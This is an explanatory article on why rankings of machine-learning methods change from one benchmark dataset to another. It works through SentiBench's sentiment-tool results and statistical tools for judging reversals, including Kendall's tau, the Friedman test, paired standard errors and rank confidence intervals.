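# Why rankings of methods change from one benchmark dataset to another, and how to read the change

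## A comparison in which the winner keeps changing

A benchmark is one or more datasets with fixed rules for scoring and comparing methods. Machine learning researchers use benchmarks to find out which method does a task best, and they often publish the results as a leaderboard, a ranking by score. The ranking usually depends on the dataset. When method A beats method B on one collection of texts or images but loses to it on another, the change is called a rank reversal. Anyone choosing a method from a table full of reversals needs to know what causes them, since some are good reasons to choose differently and others are accidents of the test.

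Sentiment analysis, the task of labelling a text by the opinion or feeling in it, usually as positive, negative or neutral, is a well-documented example. In *SentiBench*, Ribeiro, Araújo and colleagues (2016) ran 24 sentiment methods on 18 labelled datasets of tweets, social-network posts, comments and reviews, ranging from 359 to 10,662 texts. They wanted to test the tools as people actually used them, so they did not tune them to each dataset. This ruled out most methods that need labelled training data from the user. Where a tool's makers had published only a list of words, the team ran the list through the code of VADER, one of the 24 tools. Nine of the methods therefore share VADER's grammar rules and differ from it only in their word lists.

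The study compared the methods on two tasks. The two-class task used all 18 datasets with the neutral texts removed, and the methods labeled the remaining texts positive or negative. A method could leave a text unlabeled, and its scores cover only the texts it labeled. The three-class task kept the neutral texts and used the 13 datasets that had enough of them. In this task, a missing label counted as a neutral prediction.

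SentiBench is the example used below because its results are public and detailed, though they do not reflect the current state of the art. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) recounts how neural classifiers have since taken the lead on sentiment benchmarks and large language models have added another approach. According to *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), GPT-4's ratings in one multilingual comparison correlated with human ratings at 0.59 to 0.77, while those of dictionary methods correlated at 0.20 to 0.30. Even with better methods, rankings still change from one dataset to another. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) compared current systems that need no labelled examples with neural classifiers trained on each dataset. Across ten emotion datasets, the best system that needed no labelled examples was about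 one point behind on average, but on single datasets either approach won by up to 22 points.

### The winners

The table lists the winner Ribeiro and colleagues found on each dataset, with its macro-F1, a score out of 100 defined in a later paragraph. A dash marks a dataset excluded from the three-class task.

| Dataset (number of texts) | Two-class winner | Three-class winner |
|---|---|---|
| BBC comments (1,000) | SentiStrength, 83.60 | Semantria, 49.40 |
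| Digg comments (1,077) | SentiStrength, 89.80 | Umigon, 51.98 |
| New York Times comments (5,190) | SentiStrength, 78.32 | SO-CAL, 44.14 |
| TED talk comments (839) | Emoticons, 89.92 | Opinion Lexicon, 50.77 |
| YouTube comments (3,407) | SentiStrength, 93.28 | LIWC15, 57.40 |
| Runners World forum (1,046) | SentiStrength, 82.92 | Sentiment140, 52.02 |
| Myspace posts (1,041) | SentiStrength, 93.60 | LIWC15, 54.78 |
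| Debate tweets (3,238) | Sentiment140, 78.20 | Opinion Lexicon, 46.66 |
| Random tweets I (4,242) | SentiStrength, 92.94 | Umigon, 59.05 |
| Random tweets II (4,200) | VADER, 98.88 | – |
| Random tweets III (3,771) | Sentiment140, 96.73 | Umigon, 67.47 |
| Random tweets IV (500) | Emoticons, 88.60 | Umigon, 74.58 |
| Tweets from specific domains (359) | SentiStrength, 95.29 | – |
| Tweets on specific topics (3,737) | SentiStrength, 89.41 | Umigon, 53.52 |
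| SemEval 2013 tweets (6,087) | SentiStrength, 88.66 | Umigon, 61.27 |
| Movie reviews I (10,662) | SenticNet, 95.52 | – |
| Movie reviews II (10,605) | SenticNet, 94.01 | – |
| Amazon product reviews (3,708) | SentiStrength, 86.62 | – |

SentiStrength won 11 of the 18 two-class comparisons but none of the three-class ones, where six other tools split the wins on 13 datasets. A single tool's rank can also vary widely, as VADER's two-class results show. VADER came first on one set of random tweets, with a score of 98.88, but eleventh on the 359 tweets from specific domains, with 84.29. It came tenth on Digg comments and thirteenth on BBC comments, where it scored 54.81.

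Umigon, a tool built for tweets, won the three-class task on five of the six Twitter datasets and on Digg comments. On the New York Times set it came eighteenth, with a score of 24.54. The set's name is a little misleading, since Hutto and Gilbert (2014), who compiled it, describe its contents in *VADER* as sentences from 500 opinion editorials, which are very different from tweets.

The study summarized each tool by its mean rank, which is its rank on each dataset averaged over the datasets. VADER has the best three-class mean rank, 4.00 over 13 datasets, without having won any of them. It came second on five datasets, third on two, fourth, fifth and sixth on one each, and seventh on three. Umigon won six datasets, but its mean rank is only 5.77 because its rank averaged almost ten on the other seven. Counting wins instead of averaging ranks would therefore put Umigon ahead of VADER.

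### How a sentiment method reaches a label

A lexicon method scores a text from a list of words with preset values, usually with some rules for negation and emphasis. For the sentence "The food is good, but the service is horrible," VADER's list gives "good" a value of 1.9 and "horrible" −2.5. Hutto and Gilbert obtained these values by asking ten people to rate each entry on a scale from −4 to 4. Five rules then adjust the values for exclamation marks, capital letters, degree words such as "extremely", negation shortly before a word, and the word "but". The rule for "but" halves the values before it and raises those after it by half, so 1.9 becomes 0.95, −2.5 becomes −3.75, and the total is −2.80. VADER rescales the total to lie between −1 and 1 and labels the text positive above 0.05, negative below −0.05 and neutral in between, so it labels this sentence negative. A cruder lexicon method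 that only counts good and bad words would find one of each and produce a tie.

A supervised classifier has no preset values and learns to assign labels from labelled examples. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest kinds, counts how often each word occurs in the positive and negative training examples. Suppose that "horrible" was ten times as frequent in the negative examples, that "good" was twice as frequent in the positive ones, and that the remaining words and the two classes were evenly balanced. The classifier treats the words as independent, multiplies these ratios, and gets odds of ten to two, or five to one, that the sentence is negative. The label is the same as VADER's, but the ratios behind it come from the training examples, and a different set of examples would have produced different ratios. Modern neural classifiers take word order and context into account but still depend on their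 examples in this way. SentiBench includes a few trained tools, such as Sentiment140, which its makers trained on tweets containing emoticons before releasing it.

### How a method gets its score

Evaluators score a method by comparing its outputs with reference answers, called gold labels. Most of SentiBench's gold labels came from volunteers or from paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually by majority vote. One set of movie reviews used the reviewers' own star ratings. To check the labels, two of the SentiBench authors relabelled a random 1% of the sentences. Their agreement with the gold labels ranged from moderate to perfect, but the perfect agreement was on the set of 359 tweets, where 1% is about four tweets.

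A confusion table shows where a method's labels and the gold labels part ways. This one uses invented results for 100 tweets.

| | Labelled positive | Labelled neutral | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold positive (20) | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Gold neutral (70) | 7 | 60 | 3 |
| Gold negative (10) | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts with the right label. The correct ones lie on the diagonal, so accuracy here is (12 + 60 + 4) / 100, or 0.76. The other measures look at one class at a time. Precision for the negative class is the share of texts labelled negative that really are negative: 4 of 8, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the truly negative texts that the method found: 4 of 10, or 0.40. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

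F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.44. The same sums give 0.60 for the positive class and 0.85 for the neutral one. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.63. SentiBench multiplies all these figures by 100.

Macro-F1 is lower than accuracy in this example because it gives the ten negative tweets as much weight as the seventy neutral ones. In the third set of random tweets, about two thirds are neutral. PANAS-t, whose word list has just 50 entries, labelled nearly all of them neutral and reached an accuracy of 68.79 but a macro-F1 of 34.26. The choice of measure can also change which method wins. At the top of the ranking for the same set, Umigon beat Sentiment140 on macro-F1, 67.47 to 65.95, but lost on accuracy, 74.12 to 76.40. When two rankings disagree, a reader should therefore check that both use the same measure before looking for other explanations.

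### Splitting a score into parts

To reason about reversals, it helps to write each score in a results table as a sum:

score = average + method strength + dataset difficulty + method-by-dataset interaction + noise

The average is the mean of all scores in the table. Method strength is how far a method's mean over the datasets lies above or below that average. Dataset difficulty is how far a dataset's mean over the methods lies above or below it, so a hard dataset has a negative value. The interaction is the part of a score that comes from how well a method suits a dataset, beyond the method's strength and the dataset's difficulty. Noise is the part of a score that would change with a new sample of texts from the same source or another run of the same method.

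Now suppose that method A scores 80 on an easy dataset and 60 on a hard one, and method B scores 75 and 55. These four invented numbers contain strength and difficulty and nothing else. The hard dataset costs both methods 20 points, and A stays 5 points ahead. Making the hard dataset harder still would lower both scores by the same amount and leave the order alone. Next, add an interaction of 4 points that favours B on the easy dataset and A on the hard one:

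| | Easy dataset | Hard dataset | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no interaction | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| B, no interaction | 75 | 55 | 65 |
| A, with interaction | 76 | 64 | 70 |
| B, with interaction | 79 | 51 | 65 |

The means of the methods have not moved, and neither have those of the datasets, yet B now wins on the easy dataset. Subtracting B's score from A's on the same dataset shows why. The average and the difficulty appear in both scores and cancel, which leaves

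A − B = difference in strength + difference in interaction + difference in noise.

On the easy dataset, the sum is 5 − 8 + 0 = −3. The order flips when interaction and noise together are larger than the gap in strength and have the opposite sign.

The same arithmetic works on SentiBench's own scores. On the three-class task, Umigon beat VADER on the SemEval tweets by 61.27 to 58.12 and lost on the New York Times editorials by 24.54 to 42.95. Averaged over these two datasets, VADER is stronger by 7.63 points. After subtracting the effects of method strength and dataset difficulty, each of the four scores has 5.39 points left over, in Umigon's favour on the tweets and in VADER's on the editorials. On the tweets, the two leftovers add up to 10.78 points, which turns VADER's 7.63-point average lead into a 3.15-point loss.

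Those leftovers mix interaction with noise, and separating the two requires repeated measurements, which a table with one score per method and dataset doesn't have. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, met the same problem with leaderboards for AI agents, where repeated runs of the same combination are rare. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TabReliBench*, applied this kind of decomposition to models that make predictions from tables of data. They split each of 241 datasets into training and test halves five times and checked whether the interactions were similar each time. The interactions were mostly repeatable for measures of predictive quality, but less so for measures of whether a model's stated error margins were wide enough, so more of the apparent interaction in those measures was probably noise.

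The amount of interaction varies a lot from field to field. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the variation in their scores came from the datasets, and the leading models' scores rose and fell together. By contrast, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) attributes about 59% of the random variance in a set of AI safety tests to the interaction between model and benchmark, although that estimate is based on only four benchmarks.

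As Hardy and colleagues point out, difficulty cancels out of a comparison only if the methods are tested under the same conditions with the same weights. SentiBench's two-class scores do not quite meet this requirement, because each method's score covers only the texts it labelled positive or negative. On BBC comments, VADER labelled 91% of the texts this way and SentiStrength 33%, and the two sets of texts may not have been equally hard.

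### What to check, and in what order

A sensible first step is to measure how far the rankings disagree overall, because 24 methods form 276 pairs and a few reversals among them would be unremarkable. Chance is then the first cause to consider, since a reversal that noise can produce needs no further explanation. Noise can partly explain VADER's eleventh place on the 359 tweets, because AFINN, in tenth place, has the same score to two decimals.

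If the gap is too large to be due to chance, the next thing to check is the labels. Annotators of the two datasets may have drawn the line between neutral and negative in different places, or one dataset may contain far more negative texts than the other. In either case, the two rankings measure somewhat different things. It is worth asking whether the method suits the text only when the labels are comparable. Umigon, for example, seems to suit tweets better than editorials.

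The last thing to check is how each method was prepared, since this takes the most research. It includes what the method's makers trained or tuned it on, which version the evaluators ran, and with what settings. VADER's only first place warrants this check. It came on a set of 4,200 tweets that Hutto and Gilbert compiled themselves, including 200 sentences they made up to test the effects of punctuation, capitals and degree words that VADER's rules encode.

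## Measuring how far the rankings disagree

Two rankings of 24 methods will almost never match exactly, so it helps to measure how much they agree. For two datasets, the usual choices are Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation. For many datasets, statisticians use the Friedman test and a related measure, Kendall's W. Of these, Ribeiro and colleagues reported only the Friedman test for SentiBench. The other values below are new calculations from the scores and ranks they printed.

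### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau looks at the methods two at a time. A pair is concordant if the same method wins on both datasets and discordant if the winner changes, so a discordant pair is a rank reversal. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

Tau is 1 when the two orders are the same, −1 when one is the exact opposite of the other, and 0 when reversals and agreements are equally common.

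Here are the ranks of five SentiBench methods on the three-class task, counting only these five. All of them score texts from word lists.

| Method | SemEval tweets | New York Times editorials |
|---|---|---|
| Umigon | 1 (61.27) | 5 (24.54) |
| LIWC15 | 2 (58.57) | 4 (35.36) |
| VADER | 3 (58.12) | 2 (42.95) |
| Opinion Lexicon | 4 (57.38) | 3 (40.83) |
| SO-CAL | 5 (51.05) | 1 (44.14) |

Five methods form ten pairs. Umigon beats the other four on the tweets and loses to all of them on the editorials, which makes four reversals. LIWC15 beats VADER, Opinion Lexicon and SO-CAL on the tweets and loses to them on the editorials, which makes three more. VADER and Opinion Lexicon both beat SO-CAL on the tweets and lose to it on the editorials, which brings the total to nine. Only VADER and Opinion Lexicon keep their order relative to each other. Tau is therefore (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8.

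Spearman's correlation, written ρ, uses the size of each method's move. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The five methods move by 4, 2, 1, 1 and 4 places. The squares add up to 38, so ρ = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. Squaring makes Spearman's correlation more sensitive than tau to a single method that moves a long way. Stanford DM, a neural model, ranks 23rd of 24 on the SemEval tweets and third on the BBC comments. Its move accounts for 45% of the sum of squared differences between those two rankings, but only 29% of the reversed pairs.

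The five methods in the table are a deliberate choice, made to show a near-complete reversal. With all 24 methods, the same two datasets have a tau of 0.14. Ribeiro and colleagues printed full three-class scores for four datasets in their article, which allows six comparisons:

| Datasets compared | Reversed pairs, of 276 | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval tweets and random tweets III | 30 | 0.78 |
| SemEval tweets and BBC comments | 70 | 0.49 |
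| Random tweets III and BBC comments | 78 | 0.43 |
| BBC comments and New York Times editorials | 80 | 0.42 |
| SemEval tweets and New York Times editorials | 118 | 0.14 |
| Random tweets III and New York Times editorials | 138 | 0.00 |

The methods rank in much the same order on the two sets of tweets. At the other extreme, exactly half of the pairs of methods reverse order between the third set of random tweets and the editorials, so the ranking on those tweets does not help predict the ranking on the editorials.

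### Comparing many rankings at once

The 18 datasets of the two-class task form 153 pairs of rankings. The Friedman test avoids going through them one by one. It ranks the methods on each dataset and adds up each method's ranks. If every dataset put the methods in a random order, each of the 24 methods would have an average rank of about 12.5 and a rank sum of about 225. The actual sums run from 42 for SentiStrength to 425 for Emoticons DS, a word list derived from tweets with emoticons. The test statistic measures how widely the sums spread:

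FR = 12 / (rc(c + 1)) × ΣR² − 3r(c + 1),

where r is the number of datasets, c the number of methods and R a method's rank sum.

The published mean ranks are enough to check the published result. SentiStrength's mean rank of 2.33 must come from a sum of 42, because 42/18 = 2.33. The squares of all 24 sums add up to 1,463,034. The fraction in front is 12 / (18 × 24 × 25), or 1/900, and the last term is 3 × 18 × 25 = 1,350. The result is 1,463,034/900 − 1,350 = 275.59, the value Ribeiro and colleagues printed. The same steps reproduce their three-class value of 197.52.

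The paper misinterprets these values. The null hypothesis of the Friedman test is that all methods have the same expected rank, as they would if their order on each dataset were random. A large FR is therefore evidence that some methods tend to rank above others across the datasets. Ribeiro and colleagues instead describe the null hypothesis as the claim that the ranks on the different datasets are similar. Both of their values are far above the critical value of 35.17, so they conclude that there is "no single method that always achieves a consistent rank position". That may well be true, and the changing winners support it, but the test result instead shows that the datasets partly agree on the ranking.

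How much they agree is a separate question, because FR also grows with the number of datasets. Kendall's W removes most of this effect by dividing FR by its largest possible value, which it reaches when every dataset gives the same order:

W = FR / (r(c − 1)).

W is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when all methods have the same mean rank. For the two-class task, W is 275.59 / (18 × 23), or 0.67. For the three-class task, which has 13 datasets, it is 197.52 / (13 × 23), or 0.66.

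W still has a bias that matters when datasets are few. Random rankings do not cancel out perfectly, and on average they produce a W of 1/r. That is only 0.06 for 18 datasets but 0.33 for three. The fix is to convert W to the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of datasets:

mean ρ = (rW − 1) / (r − 1).

This averages 0 for random rankings, regardless of the number of datasets. For SentiBench, it is 0.65 on the two-class task and 0.63 on the three-class task.

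### Agreement within types of text

Ribeiro and colleagues also sorted the datasets into social networks, comments and reviews and repeated the Friedman test within each type. FR was smaller for each type than for the whole collection but still above the critical value, so they concluded that the ranks differed significantly even within a type. However, FR was smaller because each type has fewer datasets. W and the mean correlation, which account for the number of datasets, show more agreement in two of the three types than in the whole collection.

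| Two-class task | Datasets | FR | W | Mean ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 275.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Social networks | 9 | 175.94 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Comments | 6 | 95.59 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Reviews | 3 | 60.52 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The printed mean ranks also give the average correlation between datasets of different types. It is 0.43 for social networks and reviews, 0.56 for comments and reviews, and 0.65 for social networks and comments. For each pair of types, the calculation subtracts 12.5 from each method's mean rank on both types and multiplies the two results. The sum of the 24 products is then divided by 1,150, its value for identical rankings.

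Domain, the kind of source and setting a dataset comes from, seems to matter a lot for tweets and reviews. Rankings on two social-network datasets correlate at 0.83 on average, but rankings on a social-network dataset and a review dataset correlate at only 0.43. A few methods contribute heavily to this drop. SenticNet's mean rank is 17.22 on social networks and 4.00 on reviews. Stanford DM's goes from 22.56 to 5.33, but its makers validated it on movie reviews, which may explain the change as well as the kind of text does. Emoticons, a tool that looks only for emoticons, moves in the opposite direction, from 5.11 to 23.33. The figure for reviews needs some caution because it is based on three datasets, two of which are movie reviews.

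Comment datasets are the exception, because they agree with one another no better than they agree with the social-network datasets (0.63 against 0.65, a difference too small to interpret). Low coverage is unlikely to be the main explanation. Some methods left most texts unlabelled, so their two-class scores rest on very few texts. But the three-class task has no such gaps, and there the same six comment datasets have a mean correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.73 for social networks.

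A more likely explanation is that "comments" is a loose category. Eight of the nine social-network datasets come from Twitter, and the average text in each of the nine has between 14 and 21 words. The six comment datasets come from six different websites. Their average text has about 65 words on the BBC and Runners World forums but only 17 or 18 in the TED, YouTube and New York Times sets, and the New York Times set consists of editorial sentences rather than comments. In the table of taus above, the BBC ranking is slightly closer to both tweet rankings than to the New York Times ranking. Someone with comments from a new website should not assume that the ranking on other comment datasets will carry over.

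### Why high agreement can hide unstable winners

The winner can keep changing from one dataset to another even when the rankings have a mean correlation of 0.65. Tau, Spearman's correlation and W all cover the whole ranking, so much of the agreement can come from methods that nobody would choose.

Suppose, for example, that five poor methods join the five from the first example and finish sixth to tenth, in the same order, on both datasets. Of the 45 pairs, nine are reversals, as before, and the other 36 are concordant, so tau rises from −0.8 to 0.6 even though the order of the original five changes as much as it did before.

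The same thing can happen with many datasets. Suppose the same 12 of 24 methods form the better half on every dataset, but the order within each half is random on each dataset. Over many datasets, the mean rank of every method in the better half approaches 6.5, and that of every method in the worse half approaches 18.5. The mean Spearman correlation would be about 0.75, higher than SentiBench's 0.65, but the rankings would contain no information about which of the 12 better methods to use.

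Several methods in SentiBench do badly on almost every dataset. Emoticons DS labels nearly every text positive, and its three-class mean rank is 23.23 out of 24. PANAS-t and Emoticons label most texts neutral, and their mean ranks are 21.77 and 21.00. The rankings from any two datasets will agree that VADER is better than these three.

Leaving out such methods shows how much they contribute. On the four datasets with full three-class scores in the article, the mean Spearman correlation is 0.49 for all 24 methods and −0.25 for the six with the best mean ranks (VADER, LIWC15, AFINN, Opinion Lexicon, Semantria and Umigon). Some drop is expected because methods of similar strength change places easily, and the estimate is rough because it uses only six methods and four datasets. Still, the four rankings agree fairly well on which methods are weak but show no sign of a shared order among the best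 six.

### Which figure to report

For a reader who wants to pick one method, agreement among the top few is more useful than agreement over the whole list. A simple way to measure it is to count the methods that appear in the top five on both datasets. The SemEval tweets and the third set of random tweets share four of their top five, while the SemEval tweets and the New York Times editorials share only VADER. For a longer shortlist, one can recalculate tau or the mean correlation using only the methods on it, preferably chosen for reasons other than their scores on the same datasets.

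The reversal rate is easier to understand than tau when the question is whether "A is better than B" will still hold on another test. It is the share of pairs that change order, and without ties it equals (1 − tau) / 2. A tau of 0.78 means that 11% of pairs reverse, and a tau of 0 means that half do.

*Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compares six methods for inferring which genes control which others, using data from three human tissues and changing one part of the test at a time. Switching to another tissue reversed the order of 26 of 135 pairs of methods (19.3%). Restricting which gene pairs the methods had to judge reversed 16.3% of method pairs. Replacing the reference network, which supplies the correct answers, had the largest effect, reversing 34 of 106 (32.1%). Changing how gene names were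 matched reversed none of 165. Shuffling the scores at random reversed 50% on average, so even replacing the reference network preserved a good part of the order.

Kendiukhov rightly attaches a confidence interval to each rate, for example 24.0% to 41.5% for the reference networks. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the pairs as independent, when a single method that does unusually badly on one test can reverse several pairs at once. Like tau, the reversal rate also looks better when the comparison includes very weak methods. The gene study included random baselines, which should lose most of their comparisons on any test and so lower the rate. A report of a reversal rate therefore needs to list the methods compared.

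A method's range of ranks is useful to someone who already uses the method, or who needs one that will not fail badly on unfamiliar text. VADER and Umigon have fairly similar mean ranks on SentiBench's three-class task, but VADER's ranks range from 2 to 7 and Umigon's from 1 to 18. However, a range depends only on the best and worst results, and either may be a fluke. On the two-class task, for example, Emoticons ranks first on the TED comments and 23rd on the BBC comments, but it labelled only 12 texts in the first set and three in the second.

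## Checking whether a reversal is chance

Part of the noise in a score is sampling error. A test set is a sample of texts, and another sample from the same source would have given every method a slightly different score. If two methods are nearly equal in strength, this variation alone can reverse their order on a second test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate sampling error for language models by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger pool.

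### The standard error of a lead

Suppose methods A and B label the same 500 texts. Both are right on 366 and both are wrong on 74. Only A is right on 34, and only B is right on 26. A's accuracy is 80.0% and B's is 78.4%, so A leads by 1.6 points. The whole lead comes from the 60 texts on which only one method is right. If the methods were equally good, these 60 would be like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 34 to 26 would occur more than a third of the time.

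The standard error of the lead is the typical size of its chance variation from one test set to the next. If b is the number of items only A gets right, c the number only B gets right and n the number of items,

standard error = sqrt(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

This is the usual standard error of an average, applied to a list that has a 1 for each text only A gets right, a −1 for each text only B gets right, and a 0 for the rest. Here it is sqrt(60 − 64/500) / 500, or 1.55 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −1.4 to 4.6 points. It includes zero, so we can't tell from this test which method is better.

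Suppose A's true lead is 1.6 points. A new set of 500 texts would reverse the order about 15% of the time, which is how often chance lowers the lead by more than 1.03 standard errors (1.6/1.55). Two new sets would give opposite rankings about 26% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a lead of this size at the usual 5% significance level would require about 3,700 texts.

Some published leads rest on far fewer test examples. *Towards Trustworthy Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (Obaidi, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) compared sentiment tools on several datasets, one of which has only 341 app reviews. A fifth of these, about 68 reviews, were held out for testing. SetFit, a neural classifier, won with a micro-F1 of 0.94, and three others scored 0.93. Micro-F1 equals accuracy here, so one review changes the score by about 0.015. The printed lead is only 0.01 because the scores are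 rounded (64 correct out of 68 is 0.941, and 63 is 0.926). SetFit probably won by a single review, so if one of the other three beat it on the next dataset, chance would be enough to explain the reversal. The paper lists statistical testing of the differences as future work.

### Why the comparison must be paired

The formula above is for a paired comparison, which matches the two methods' results text by text. An unpaired calculation uses only the two accuracies, as if each method had labelled a different set of 500 texts, and gives a standard error of 2.57 points instead of 1.55. That is too large, because texts that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when both label the same texts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) did both calculations for 40 comparisons between language models, and the unpaired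 one typically required 2.15 times as many questions.

McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for comparing classifiers on the same items, also uses only b and c. It divides (b − c)² by b + c, and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The example gives 64/60, or 1.07, which is not significant. The result depends on b + c as well as on the size of the lead. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) compares a split of 11 to 1 with one of 25 to 15. Both are leads of ten items, but the first gives 8.3 and the second 2.5.

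Published tables rarely include b and c, but the accuracies give an upper limit on their sum. Every text that only A gets right is an error by B, and vice versa, so b + c cannot exceed the two methods' combined errors. On SentiBench's third set of random tweets, Sentiment140 and Umigon together made about 1,866 errors on 3,771 texts, so the standard error of Sentiment140's lead in accuracy is at most 1.14 points. The lead is 2.28 points, at least about twice the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

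Testing Umigon's lead on macro-F1 for the same tweets requires a different method, usually a paired bootstrap, because macro-F1 is not an average over texts. An evaluator draws 3,771 tweets from the test set at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates both methods' scores on them. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the lead varies. The bootstrap requires each method's label for every tweet.

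These calculations also assume that the texts are independent. SentiBench's New York Times set has 5,190 texts from only 500 editorials, and texts from the same editorial share a topic and a style. Miller found that allowing for such groups can triple the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, a model's standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### Near ties and the mix of items

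A lead larger than sampling error can still depend on the kinds of items in the test. Zheng and Yang studied this in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026), using records of which questions thousands of language models had answered correctly on five benchmarks. They sorted the models by name into five families, such as Llama and Qwen, and looked for items that a family's models get right more often than their general ability would predict. Educational testers call this differential item functioning.

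For each benchmark, Zheng and Yang kept the half of the items that favoured particular families least. They chose these items separately within each subject and difficulty band and weighted them so that the mix of subjects and difficulty stayed the same. To avoid tailoring the items to the models they were ranking, they split the models into two groups by the account that uploaded them. They selected items using one group, scored the other group on them, and then swapped.

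The main comparison covers near ties, meaning pairs of models from different families and uploaders that scored within one point of each other on the full benchmark. Removing half of any test will reverse some near ties, so the study also scored the models on 1,000 random subsets with the same number of items and the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on the selected half | Reversed on a random half (median) |
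|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Overall, the rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau between the full and reduced benchmarks was 0.90 to 0.95, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs reversed. But in four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the near ties reversed, more than on any of the 1,000 random subsets. The fifth, WinoGrande, had no more reversals than random removal produced.

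The random subsets approximate sampling error well. Removing a random half of the items changes a lead about as much as drawing a new test set of the original size, because the remaining half is part of the original. Chance alone would therefore reverse roughly 11% to 35% of these near ties. The rate is highest for WinoGrande, which has 1,267 items, far fewer than the other four.

The additional reversals in the other four benchmarks come from how well particular items suit particular models, so they are a form of method-by-dataset interaction. Family differences explain only part of them, because near-tied models from the same family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often than on random subsets. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the excess over random removal fell from 17–29 points to 8–23 with a different statistical adjustment for ability.

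A reversal on the selected half means that a lead of less than a point may not hold when the mix of items changes, and two separately collected datasets will almost always differ in their mix. It does not mean that the original order was wrong, because the selected half is not a better test than the full benchmark.

### A range of ranks for each method

A leaderboard can show this uncertainty by giving each method a range of ranks, called a rank confidence interval. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build the range from paired tests between a method and each of its rivals. If 1 is the best rank,

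best possible rank = 1 + number of rivals that are significantly better,

worst possible rank = number of methods − number of rivals that are significantly worse.

Suppose five methods score 80, 75, 74, 73 and 65, and any lead of three points or more is significant. The first method is significantly better than all the others, so its range is only rank 1, and the last is significantly worse than all the others, so its range is only rank 5. Each of the middle three has one method significantly above it and one significantly below it, so all three have a range of 2 to 4.

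Ranges are often widest in the middle of a table because scores tend to bunch there. A method in the middle also has methods with similar scores both above and below it, while the top method has them only below.

The width also depends on what the evaluator counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt, which gave 570,000 answers per model. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had its own rank. But this ignores the links between answers to the same question or on the same subject, and the result applies only to those questions and prompts. To see what might happen on new subjects, they then treated each subject as one observation. The ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

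### Variation between training runs

A lexicon method always gives a text the same label. A neural classifier usually starts from partly random settings and is trained on examples in random order, so training it twice on the same data produces two slightly different classifiers. A standard error based only on the test set does not include this variation.

Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained seven classifiers 100 times each to label the sentiment of sentences from financial news. BERT, a neural language model, had an average F1 of 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between runs. A support vector machine, an older and simpler classifier, scored 0.89 every time. Yuan and Zobel also resampled each classifier's test results to measure sampling error separately. The BERT results they resampled had an F1 of 0.96, with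 a standard deviation of 0.006. Someone who saw only those results would have confidently ranked BERT above the support vector machine, although BERT scored lower on average across the 100 runs.

Yuan and Zobel suggest that such swings may explain why published studies rank these models differently. But they did not tune the neural models, which may have made the swings unusually large. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three image classifiers 50 times on each of three datasets and found standard deviations of only 0.13 to 0.69 points.

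Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a language model to reason in Greek and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from three runs of the same training recipe. The spread was larger than any of the differences between recipes they had been trying to explain.

Run-to-run variation can decide the winner when the methods are similar. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared four variants of a tool for interpreting language models, training each variant three times. On nine of 34 measures, each round of training produced a different winner.

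If an evaluator trains each method R times, and the standard deviations between runs are s_A and s_B, the standard error of the average lead is roughly

sqrt(SE² + (s_A² + s_B²)/R),

where SE is the sampling error from the paired formula. In the 500-text example, a standard deviation of one point for each method would raise the standard error from 1.55 to 2.10 points with one run each, or to 1.67 with five. A larger test set reduces only the first term, and more runs reduce only the second.

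### Many comparisons

At the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 comparisons between equally good methods gives a false alarm. Even if all of SentiBench's methods were equally good, about 14 of the 276 pairs would differ significantly on each dataset by chance. Anyone who scans a large table for striking reversals is making hundreds of comparisons, even without running any tests.

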